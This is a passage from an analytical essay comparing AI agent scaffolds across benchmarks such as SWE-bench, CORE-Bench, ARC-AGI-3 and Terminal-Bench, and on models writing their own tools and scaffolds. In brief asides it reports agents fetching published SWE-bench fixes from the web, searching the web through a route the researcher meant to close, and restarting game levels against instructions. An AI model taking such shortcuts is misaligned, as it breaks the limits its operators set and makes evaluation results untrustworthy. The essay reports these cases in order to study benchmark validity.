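| Trained by reinforcement (SandMLE) | 83.9% | 77.4% |

Fine-tuning by imitation made the model much worse at using MLE-Agent, reducing the number of contests in which it made valid submissions from 44 to 11. But the same fine-tuned copy beat the original in AIDE, so fine-tuning doesn't harm performance in every unfamiliar scaffold. The reinforcement-trained copy transferred better, but this may not be due to reinforcement alone, because it practised on 14 times as many tasks. A valid submission also only has to be in the right form. When predictions were ranked against people's, the reinforcement-trained copy scored only slightly higher than the original in AIDE, at 28.7 compared with 26.0.

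Programming agents show a similar pattern. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open models that developers had fine-tuned to fix software, two of them on records from the scaffold OpenHands. One of those two, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, scored 49.7% in OpenHands but 20.4% in the plain scaffold mini-SWE-agent. The model it started from had scored 25.2% and 14.0%, so fine-tuning added over 24 points in OpenHands and about six in mini-SWE-agent.

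Training raised the score of SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, another of their models, more in mini-SWE-agent's plain loop (from 8.0% to 37.6%) than in OpenHands (from 29.0% to 52.6%), though the trained model still scored higher in OpenHands. It fell below its base model only in OpenCode, from 18.4% to 8.4%, because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls. That drop is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can fix bugs.

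Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *CoTrace* (2026), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced gains of 10 or more tasks on one benchmark, in a scaffold developed alongside the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a basic scaffold, the fine-tuned model did no better than the original, and the reinforcement-trained model solved about one more task of 89. The smaller gains could be due to the tasks or the scaffold, since both changed at once. But on SWE-bench Lite, the reinforcement-trained model scored highest in both scaffolds tested.

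Leading commercial models seem to depend less on one scaffold. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI than in OpenAI's own Codex, and Opus 5 did better in OpenHands than in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 4. Developers now also check for overfitting to one scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes tests in eight set-ups and concludes that the model's abilities transfer well.

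### Why a plain shell is weak evidence of breadth

A model that doesn't depend on a particular scaffold can still be specialised in a kind of task. Suppose two models each solve 80% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell and no scripted procedure, but only one was trained on huge numbers of software repairs. The other model's score is better evidence of general ability, because it had to rely on abilities learned elsewhere, which might also help it with other unfamiliar work. Under Chollet's formula, a procedure counts towards priors and experience whether it is written into the scaffold or learned from training data.

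The model may even have had access to the answers, because SWE-bench's fixes are public on GitHub. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access, but that doesn't remove any fixes a model learned in training.

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, reduces this problem. Epoch AI says Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. The benchmark currently runs all models in mini-SWE-agent. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 39% on the related SWE-Bench Pro, solved none. Familiarity with older material may explain some of that drop, but DeepSWE is also harder. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, its instructions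 are briefer and its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code.

GPT-5.5's 70% is therefore good evidence that a strong model can handle new programming tasks without a script. But this evidence only covers programming, which companies have strong reasons to train for because the work is valuable and they can use tests to reward success automatically. Held-out tasks were meant to keep a scaffold's developer from preparing for the test. Since a model's developer can also prepare for it through training, the tasks must be new to that developer too. Outsiders can seldom verify this because companies rarely publish what they trained on.

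## One general scaffold against specialised agents on three benchmarks

The scores for mini-SWE-agent's plain loop all come from programming. To find out what a developer gives up by not specialising, researchers have to run the same general-purpose scaffold on several kinds of work and compare it each time with a scaffold made for that work. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks from programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. On three of these benchmarks, they set out to compare their own general scaffold with a specialised one.

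### What each scaffold contained

The general scaffold gives the model web search, a browser, a Python interpreter, a command shell, tools for reading and editing files, and access to a vision model that answers questions about images. The model makes a new plan every four steps and can take up to 200 steps. Kapoor and colleagues keep all this the same across benchmarks and add only what each benchmark needs to run, such as the required answer format.

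CORE-Agent is the specialised scaffold for CORE-Bench Hard, in which the agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper. The agent must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's creators also wrote CORE-Agent, and its prompts direct the model specifically towards reproducing papers. It uses the same software library as the general scaffold, so the two are more alike than most competing scaffolds.

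SWE-agent was the specialised scaffold for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its specialisation is in its commands for searching and editing code.

### The size of the gaps

With the same model, CORE-Agent beat the general scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 on another benchmark. Each set of 12 covers nine models, three of which ran at two levels of reasoning effort. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that general scaffolds lose substantial accuracy, but their appendix supports this much better for one of these benchmarks than for the other.

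| Model | CORE-Bench Hard: CORE-Agent | CORE-Bench Hard: general | SWE-bench Verified Mini: SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified Mini: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 35.6% | 54% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 24.4% | 37.8% | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 11.1% | 46% | 12% |
| o3 | 24.4% | 22.2% | 46% | 0% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 26.7% | 35.6% | 50% | 2% |
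| GPT-4.1 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 44% | 2% |

Over all 12 comparisons, SWE-agent's average lead was 27 percentage points. CORE-Agent's was only four or five points, about two papers out of 45. Most scores come from a single run, so a lead that small could be luck. If each comparison were a coin toss between equally good scaffolds, a given one would win nine or more out of 12 about 7% of the time, and 11 or more only 0.3% of the time. These percentages make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because every comparison uses the same tasks.

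The count of nine is slightly uncertain because the appendix lists two releases of DeepSeek R1. CORE-Agent wins ten comparisons if one uses the January release for both scaffolds.

SWE-agent's lead varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 8 to 12 points lower with the general scaffold, while OpenAI's models scored 34 to 48 points lower. o3 solved 23 of the 50 tasks with SWE-agent and none with the general scaffold. The model was the same in both cases, so the score of zero suggests that it couldn't work with the general scaffold at all, perhaps because it failed to submit its changes properly. Kapoor and colleagues didn't analyse the SWE-bench logs, which might have settled this.

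The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Its advantage on SWE-bench is overstated, because SWE-agent reuses earlier input at a discount and Kapoor and colleagues charged it the full price. Total cost also doesn't reflect how many tasks an agent solved. With Opus 4.1 at high reasoning, the general scaffold cost about $17 per solved task and SWE-agent about $59. With GPT-4.1, the general scaffold cost $52 for the one task it solved, while SWE-agent cost $18 per solved task.

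Kapoor and colleagues left some incomplete comparisons out of their main count, and the results of these were mixed. On ScienceAgentBench, which consists of data-analysis tasks from published research, the specialised scaffold was better and cheaper with all seven models that ran in both scaffolds. On GAIA, a set of varied questions for a general assistant, the general scaffold beat a dedicated research agent in six of nine comparisons, once by 28 points. The general scaffold therefore did best on the benchmark with the most varied questions.

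### Test examples in a prompt

The third planned comparison was on TAU-bench Airline, where an agent helps simulated customers book and change flights. The benchmark's official code included a specialised agent whose prompt contained worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 running it when an automated search of the logs revealed that some of those examples came from the test itself, so they discarded the results. This left no specialised agent to compare with the general scaffold, which scored between 10% with DeepSeek R1 and 56% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

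In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues distinguished four levels of generality and specified what a benchmark must hold back at each level to prevent such shortcuts.

| Level of generality | What the benchmark covers | What it must hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as school mathematics problems | Further examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
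| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a website that gets a new layout | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The last column is generous because it counts a stated plan to create a held-out set as having one. Seven of the 17 benchmarks had neither a held-out set nor a plan for one.

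The top score in 2024 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, is misleading as a measure of web browsing in general. The agent STeP scored 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next, but its developers had written procedures for the particular tasks in the benchmark. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP adds "/user/" and the person's name to the web address, which works until the site changes its addresses. Small risks like this add up. If each procedure has a 2% chance of failing and a task needs 24 of them, the agent will finish about 62% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame STeP's developers, who were working on tasks known in advance.

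On this scale, CORE-Bench and SWE-bench each cover one task, so an agent could lead on either and still fail completely at other tasks. The general scaffold's developers built it to run on several of the leaderboard's benchmarks, so none of these was a held-out domain.

### Two browser scaffolds and no single gain

Even with proper held-out tasks, a single number couldn't measure what a scaffold adds. The leaderboard's clearest evidence for this comes from Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites. Kapoor and colleagues tested two specialised scaffolds on it. BrowserUse controls the browser through automation software, while SeeAct relies on screenshots.

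| Model | BrowserUse | SeeAct | Effect of switching to SeeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 42.3% | +10.3 |
| o3 | 29.0% | 39.0% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% | −6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% | −3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 28.3% | −10.0 |

Kapoor and colleagues summarise the pattern as Claude models doing better with BrowserUse and OpenAI models with SeeAct, although GPT-4.1 is an exception.

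The effect of switching scaffolds depends on the model. The difference S(*m*, SeeAct, *D*) − S(*m*, BrowserUse, *D*) is about +10 points for GPT-5 and −10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If each scaffold added a fixed number of points, the difference would be the same for every model. The average gain from switching to SeeAct over all ten comparisons is about one point, which describes none of the models well. The ranking of models also depends on the scaffold, since GPT-5 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 14 points in SeeAct and loses by six in BrowserUse.

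A scaffold can also fail to improve accuracy. On SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, o4-mini at low reasoning effort solved 9.2% with a plain prompt, at a cost of $1.74. The best result with tools was also 9.2%, which o3 achieved at a cost of $111.

### Claude Code against CORE-Agent

Two months after the leaderboard paper, CORE-Agent lost its lead on CORE-Bench Hard to a scaffold that used Claude Code. Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the leaderboard team, sent them the scaffold, and they published their check of his results as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

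| Model | CORE-Agent (best run) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Code was not designed for reproducing papers, yet it beat CORE-Agent, the specialised scaffold, with three of the four models. With Opus 4.5 it also cost less, at $87 against CORE-Agent's $169 on the team's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The team then corrected grading errors by hand and removed one impossible task, which raised Claude Code's score from 78% to 95%. The team reported no such correction for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is between CORE-Agent's 42% and Claude Code's original 78%.

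The team's own general scaffold reached only 33% with Opus 4.5, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. With the same model on the same papers, it did worse than the specialised CORE-Agent, while Claude Code, another general scaffold, did much better than CORE-Agent. The October result therefore seems to reflect a weakness of one general scaffold more than a disadvantage of generality. But Claude Code is a programming tool, and reproducing a paper is largely programming, so Claude Code is general only in comparison with CORE-Agent.

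The team offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

Later results are evidence against the second explanation. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) fixed 15 faulty tasks in the benchmark and dealt with 20 that allowed shortcuts. On the 39 tasks of the new version, the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent, less than eight points below its score with Claude Code, so faults in the original benchmark may account for much of the earlier gap.

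CORE-Agent seems to suit GPT-5.4 unusually badly. The model scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex. Training for Codex could explain some of this gap, but GPT-5.4 also scored 84.6% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that OpenAI didn't make, though it used more reasoning there.

The logs help to explain why. With CORE-Agent, models often used a vision model to read the answer off a chart when they could have taken it from the program's text output. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of its runs with CORE-Agent and 1% of its runs with Codex. Reading a chart worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but it worked only about half the time when the model had given up on that code.

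In one task, both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 found that CORE-Agent's links to the data were broken. Opus 4.6 repaired the links and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. The scaffold created the same obstacle for both models, but its effect on the score depended on how each model responded.

Equal scores can also hide such differences. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded in only one of the two scaffolds. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved in at least one of the scaffolds tested.

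Nadgir and colleagues also ran the kind of test that the 2024 paper recommended at the task-specific level. They wrote 19 reproduction tasks, mostly from fields the benchmark had not covered, such as physics, engineering and economics. Twelve configurations of Codex scored between 84% and 100%, so its success extended to new subjects. They also ran CORE-Agent on an early version of this set to find faulty tasks but published no scores from those runs, so readers can't tell whether the specialised scaffold's success extended to these subjects too.

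### Seven general scaffolds on engineering work

*PLE* (short for "Physical-Engineering's Last Exam"; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, October 2026) tests general scaffolds on work further from what they were built for. Its 85 tasks come from electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Each comes with a project folder, averaging about 61 files, that includes drawings, spreadsheets, emails and outdated revisions. The agent has to produce what a client would pay for, such as a cable schedule, a corrected cost estimate or a three-dimensional model of a building's pipes and wiring.

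Han and colleagues ran 12 models in the same seven scaffolds, three times per task. All seven are general-purpose or programming agents, and none contains procedures for engineering. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, scored from 47.3% in the lean scaffold Pi to 50.6% in Claude Code. Its average score had a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points across repeated runs in the same scaffold, so much of the difference between scaffolds may be chance.

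For 10 of the 12 models, the best and worst scaffolds were less than four points apart. The two exceptions were Google models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2% in Claude Code and 31.1% in OpenHands, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 28.2% in Claude Code and 17.8% in Hermes. The differences between models were far larger, with about 50 points separating the best from the worst.

The results showed little sign that models need their own company's scaffold. Both of these Gemini models did best in Anthropic's Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did best in Google's Antigravity, though only by a point or two. The scaffold affected cost much more than scores. Opus 5.5 cost $35 per task in Codex and under $13 in OpenCode, with scores two points apart.

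All seven scaffolds give the model the access to files and code that it needs, so the small differences between them don't mean that scaffolds add little on engineering work. Han and colleagues had no minimal scaffold as a baseline, so they measured how much the choice among seven capable scaffolds matters, but not how much any of them improves on a minimal one.

Even with the best scaffold for each task, Opus 5.5 would still score below 50% on 35 of the 85 tasks. On the repaired CORE-Bench, by contrast, a perfect choice of scaffold would have raised Opus 4.5's score to 100%. On the 41 tasks that engineers and AI agents wrote together, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code met 91% of the requirements on average, but only 41% of its designs met every requirement for safety and feasibility.

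A scaffold written by engineers might help with that, for example by checking each design against the building code before submission. Han and colleagues didn't test one, but they are opening the benchmark to other people's agents. They will publish 29 tasks and keep 56 private, so a developer could build a specialised scaffold using the public tasks and then test it on engineering tasks it wasn't prepared for.

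## One unchanged agent in puzzles, mazes and terminal tasks

A specialised scaffold may outperform a general one only because it contains something extra, such as a better tool or a fact about the task. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Sergey Rodionov of the AI organisation SingularityNET tried to rule this out by comparing a general agent with one specialised in ARC-AGI-3 games, when both had the same basic information about the games and the same general-purpose tools. The specialised agent still scored higher at every model setting he tested.

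Rodionov had some reason to expect otherwise. His July study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared four versions of an ARC-AGI-3 agent. The simplest had to keep a written description of each game. The most demanding also had to maintain a working simulation of the game, simplify it regularly and check it against every recorded move. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.4% with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort to 72.5% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. With the same model and effort level, the best and worst versions were only 5 to 14 points apart. But all four versions used the same control script, which he had written for ARC-AGI-3, so the study couldn't show how much that script contributed.

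### The agent and its three environments

The general agent consists of OpenAI's Codex and a small control script. Codex has a shell, Python and a folder for its own files. If Codex stops before the task is over, the script resumes the conversation with a reminder to continue. The script checks only whether the task has ended and whether Codex has acted since the last reminder.

Every environment connects to the agent in the same way. The environment first gives the agent a text explaining the goal and the permitted actions. The agent then submits one action at a time and receives files in return, such as a picture of a game board or the contents of a terminal screen. Rodionov kept the agent's code, prompts and tools the same in all three environments.

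The first environment was the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The second was a set of 106 mazes from AGI Maze, which Potapov developed at SingularityNET and described in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026). The agent has to find a key, use it to collect a treasure and leave through a hidden exit. It can't see the walls, and only a text message tells it when it has run into one. Some mazes have rivers that carry the agent downstream in an unknown direction, or pits that move it to other pits. The third environment was the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which have time limits.

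Someone still has to write a description of each environment, and the one for ARC-AGI-3 includes advice: later levels often extend earlier rules, animations are important evidence, and the agent should avoid restarting a level unless it has lost. Because of this advice, the scores can't be compared with official ones. Both versions of the general agent received the same description, though, so it can't explain differences between their scores.

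### An instruction to stop and report

Rodionov changed only one instruction in the original prompt, which was to continue until the task was complete. The new instruction was to continue while Codex could "proceed confidently" and otherwise to stop and report the problem. Nobody reads the report, and the script just sends Codex a reminder of the goal, a suggestion to reread the description if necessary, and the same instruction again.

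Rodionov tested both versions with GPT-5.5 at high and extra-high effort and with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high and maximum effort. The new instruction raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score at all four settings, by 1.37 to 7.29 points. The table also includes the specialised agent and a version with a scripted restart, which is discussed below. The figures in brackets are costs in millions of "cost tokens". One token that the model writes counts as much as six that it reads for the first time or 60 that it rereads at a discount.

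| Model and effort | Original | Stop and report | Plus scripted restart | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

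Each average comes from only two or three runs, and some of the gains are fragile. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the whole gain comes from one run that scored 58.5%. The other two scored about 49%, slightly below the original's average. GPT-5.5 at high effort is the only setting where every run with the new instruction beat every run without it. The specialised agent's lead is much more secure, because at all four settings its worst run beat the best run of the general agent with the new instruction.

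Results for the other two environments are below, with the original version's score first and the new version's second. In half of the maze tests, the agent solved seven tutorial mazes before the scored one.

| Model and effort | Mazes alone | Mazes after tutorials | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 50.9% → 51.6% | 46.7% → 49.2% | 79.4% → 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 63.3% → 66.7% | 58.4% → 58.2% | 82.8% → 83.7% |
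| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 60.4% → 63.3% | 62.6% → 65.7% | 84.3% → 86.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 69.4% → 71.9% | 68.0% → 73.3% | 86.9% → 85.4% |

Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and didn't use maze results to select it, so the mazes are a held-out test. The new version scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. If the instruction made no difference, the new version would score higher in at least seven about 3.5% of the time. But he chose the scoring rule during the analysis. A maze earns full marks if the agent solves it within 70% of the benchmark's move budget, a threshold he based on eight games by one practised player. If we simply count the mazes solved within the full budget, the new version did better in six of eight comparisons.

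On Terminal-Bench the changes ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points, or at most two tasks. This is well within the variation between runs, since the original version's three runs with Sol at extra-high effort scored from 79.8% to 87.6%. Rodionov discarded five sets of runs because the agent had tried to search the web through a route he had failed to close. If he had kept the discarded set for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the new version would have averaged 82.4%, slightly below the original instead of slightly above it.

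With either instruction, the agent that also plays mazes and coloured-grid games did about as well on Terminal-Bench as two systems using other scaffolds. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 in ordinary Codex at 83.4%, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Sol at 85.8% in a scaffold from the benchmark's own developers.

The new instruction usually raised the agent's cost, by 2% to 52% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 7% to 40% on the mazes, so the gains may partly come from extra reasoning. A better agent also costs more because it reaches later levels and has more work to do. Rodionov didn't run the versions at equal cost, but his figures allow a rough comparison. GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 45.9% with the new instruction and the scripted restart, using 42.2 million cost tokens. The original agent at extra-high effort scored 50.5% using 16.1 million. Raising the effort setting was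 therefore a better first step than adding a scaffold for improving GPT-5.5's score at high effort. The study had no setting above maximum effort for Sol, and the specialised agent still led by seven points there.

### Who restarts a lost game

The specialised agent is an updated version of the simplest agent from the July study. It sorts its records by level and attempt, requires Codex to keep a written account of how the game works, and has the script restart lost games. The general agent could do most of this itself, because it has information about levels and attempts and its prompt lets it reorganise its records freely.

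Rodionov says the specialised agent supplies no additional rules or solutions. This is true of individual games, but some prompts described in the July study do more than organise the work. If Codex keeps losing on the first level, for example, the script sends a prompt saying that it may be missing a simple visual cue. Such advice on how to play this kind of game may account for some of the lead.

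Rodionov isolated the effect of the scripted restart by adding only that to the general agent with the new instruction. He told Codex to report a lost game and not to restart by itself. The script then restarted the level and resumed the conversation. This raised the average score by 11.1 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort and by 2.4 points with Sol at maximum effort. Across the four settings, it closed about 34% to 60% of the gap to the specialised agent.

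The script could have helped in two ways. The more obvious is that it kept Codex from breaking a rule already in the environment's description, either by restarting too early or by continuing in a lost game. Rodionov had noticed in July that Codex occasionally restarted levels despite an instruction not to, but the October study doesn't report how often Codex broke the rule. The script also made Codex stop after every loss and receive a reminder of its goal, and this pause may have helped instead.

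The scripted restart tripled GPT-5.5's cost at high effort but raised Sol's by only 5% to 11%, so extra reasoning is a weaker explanation for Sol's gains.

Whether stronger models need the specialised scaffold less depends on how we measure its advantage. Its lead over the general agent with the new instruction fell from 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to seven with Sol at maximum effort. But the general agent already scored 91% with Sol, which left at most nine points to gain. The specialised scaffold gained 28% of the points the general agent missed with GPT-5.5, and 76% with Sol. These games are now too easy for us to tell whether its advantage is disappearing.

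### Practice that lowered scores

In the tutorial mazes, the agent could see the whole map and its own position. It then had to solve a maze with a hidden map. This maze came in the same conversation, so the agent could use whatever it had learned.

The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score at both effort settings, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. They raised Sol's by a little over two points at extra-high effort. At maximum effort, they lowered the original version's score by 1.3 points and raised the new version's by 1.4. They raised the cost every time.

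Rodionov didn't establish why GPT-5.5 did worse after practice. Perhaps it learned the wrong habit, since planning a route straight away works well on an open map, while a hidden one requires careful exploration. The longer conversation may also have distracted it.

### Having a procedure and using it

An agent can have a procedure available without following it reliably. Researchers call a version of this the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a correct algorithm for a problem but fails to follow it when solving the problem directly.

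*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measured how well agents recognised problems separately from how well they responded to them. The agents managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and wrote down each week what they thought was happening. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, identified 84% to 88% of hidden problems such as a failing supplier, typically within a week. Two of the four still did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that used none of the warning signs. Those two recognised the problems slightly faster than the others but responded badly, in some cases by spending more on protection than it was worth.

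Written procedures, which developers often supply to agents as "skills", have the same problem. In *SkillsBench* (2026), they raised scores by an average of 16.6 points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 depending on the configuration. However, *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that two agents opened the instructions in nearly nine out of ten episodes but didn't always act on the rules they had read. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 consulted a general workflow in 105 of 107 planning and optimisation tasks, but a specialised method in only 35.

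A scaffold can close part of this gap by enforcing the procedure. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that lacks the right method from one that has it but doesn't follow it completely. Its scaffold divides work into stages and makes the agent pass checks before moving on. This raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 83.1% to 92.1%, so Rodionov's agent had room to improve there too. However, Qin and colleagues had developed the stages and checks on Terminal-Bench. When they applied the same approach to business tasks, scores rose by more than five points on the tasks used for development but by only about one point on held-out tasks.

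Giving a script more control can also make an agent fail more often. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compares giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a complete customer-service procedure in its prompt with having a script feed it one step at a time. The scripted version failed in 17% of insurance conversations, compared with 5% for the full prompt. It also failed more often in travel booking and technical support. The script made the model choose a branch at each junction without seeing the whole procedure, and a wrong choice early on spoiled the rest of the conversation. Rodionov's script, by contrast, took over a single decision with an obvious right answer and left the rest to Codex.

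This complicates Lao Mein's suggestion that the hard part of a job may be in the scaffold. The restart rule fits in one sentence, and Codex had it from the beginning. The developer supplied consistency, which is much easier to provide than the judgement Egypt's planners gave their officers. But Rodionov's results support Lao Mein's other point, that much valuable intelligence lies in organising one's own work. Codex had everything it needed to sort its records, describe each game and restart at the right time, yet it scored higher when a developer told it to do these things or did them for it.

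How far this extends is uncertain. Rodionov tested the specialised agent only on ARC-AGI-3, so its methods might help with mazes or make no difference there. Two of his three environments are games, and all three have goals that a program can check. Some command-line work is also much harder, as Sol's score of only 34.4% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 shows. The study shows that one general agent can do well in quite different settings, but these settings are a tiny and untypical sample of people's mental work.

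Codex could write and run its own programs, so it could have put the restart rule into a script before its first move, without a developer supplying it.

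## Scaffolds that models write and revise

Lao Mein and Greenblatt agreed in 2024 that a capable agent should be able to build its own scaffold. Agents now write programs during a task to help with that task alone, and models also revise scaffolds over many tasks so that developers can use the finished versions on new ones. Programs written during a task have produced clear gains, at least in games, but the evidence that revised scaffolds help with new tasks is mixed.

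### Tools written during a game

GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in its official ARC-AGI-3 runs. ARC Prize also ran the model in PRO-LONG, the Duke team's scaffold, where it could write and run code. Astra built a different set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a route-finding program, `maze_solver.py`. It then put the rules of combat into `combat_solver.py` and the patrols' movements into `patrol_solver.py`, and used `sync_state.py` to check its predictions against what happened on the board.

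Strands Agents report that Claude Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts in their own near-perfect run, or about 29 for each of the 25 games. They don't say how many of these the model needed. In both cases people supplied the log of past moves and a way to run code, but not a maze solver.

Neither report includes a run in which the same agent couldn't write tools. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used VISTA, a scaffold that shows the model each board as an image, and varied what the model could change while it played. Every version had 2,000 actions per game.

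| What the model could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 21.1% |
| Its notes | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| Its notes, tools, written procedures and automatic rules | 77.5% | 38.2% |

Full freedom raised both models' scores by about 80%, or 34 points for Opus 4.8 and 17 for Terra. Opus 4.8 did better with full freedom than with the fixed scaffold on 19 of the 25 games and worse on four. On average, Opus 4.8 wrote 11 tools per game and Terra wrote 20, and both ran each tool about ten times. They hardly ever wrote automatic rules.

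The game TR87, on which the earlier Duke scaffold had raised the score from zero to near-perfect, shows how the tools helped. When Terra could only keep notes, it misjudged the size of the symbols on the board, couldn't compare them reliably, and resorted to trying combinations. It cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one program to extract each symbol and another to compare symbols in every rotation and reflection, and finished the game in 256 actions. Opus 4.8 finished LP85, a puzzle with rotating rings of tiles, under both conditions, but the last level took it 133 actions when it could only keep notes and 20 after it wrote a search program. The human baseline for that level is 159 actions.

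Part of this gain comes from access to code, because the more restricted versions did not let the model analyse the images with a program. Terra still had to work out that symbols match when rotated, and then write a program to check it.

A second test by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem. In each of five long games from the EdgeBench benchmark, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator, the agent spent 12 hours writing and improving a program that plays the game. Both versions of the agent ran in Claude Code or Codex and could write any code. In one version, a model also revised the scaffold after every three submissions or two hours. This raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, a relative gain of about 11% across the two models. The benefit was modest, and the score fell in three of the ten pairings of model and game.

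A patrol solver for tu93 is as narrow as any script the Egyptian planners wrote. But the agent can write another solver for the next game, so narrow tools limit it less than they would if a developer had to write them. The agent does need feedback, and a game shows immediately whether a prediction was right, which makes faulty tools easy to find and correct.

### How an automatic search revises a scaffold

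In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) keep the model *m* fixed and search for the scaffold *h* that gives the highest score S(*m*, *h*, *D*) across many tasks. Their program first runs a few existing scaffolds on a set of tasks and saves each scaffold's code, its scores and a full record of what the model did. A coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) then reads these files, looks for the causes of failure and writes new scaffolds. The program checks that the new scaffolds run, scores them on the same tasks and saves the results for the next round. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

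In a search for scaffolds that sort text into categories, the median candidate scored 50.0% when the coding agent could read the full records, and 34.6% when it could read only the code and the scores.

The log of a search on Terminal-Bench 2 shows the coding agent working much like a human engineer. The starting scaffold scored 64.4%. The agent's first two versions fixed different suspected bugs, but both also added instructions to clean up files, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the agent noticed that both failed versions included the clean-up instructions, so it removed them, kept two of the fixes and scored 63.3%. The best version in the run came after three more failures, when the agent left the existing code alone and added a single command that runs before the model's first step and lists the available files, programming languages and package managers.

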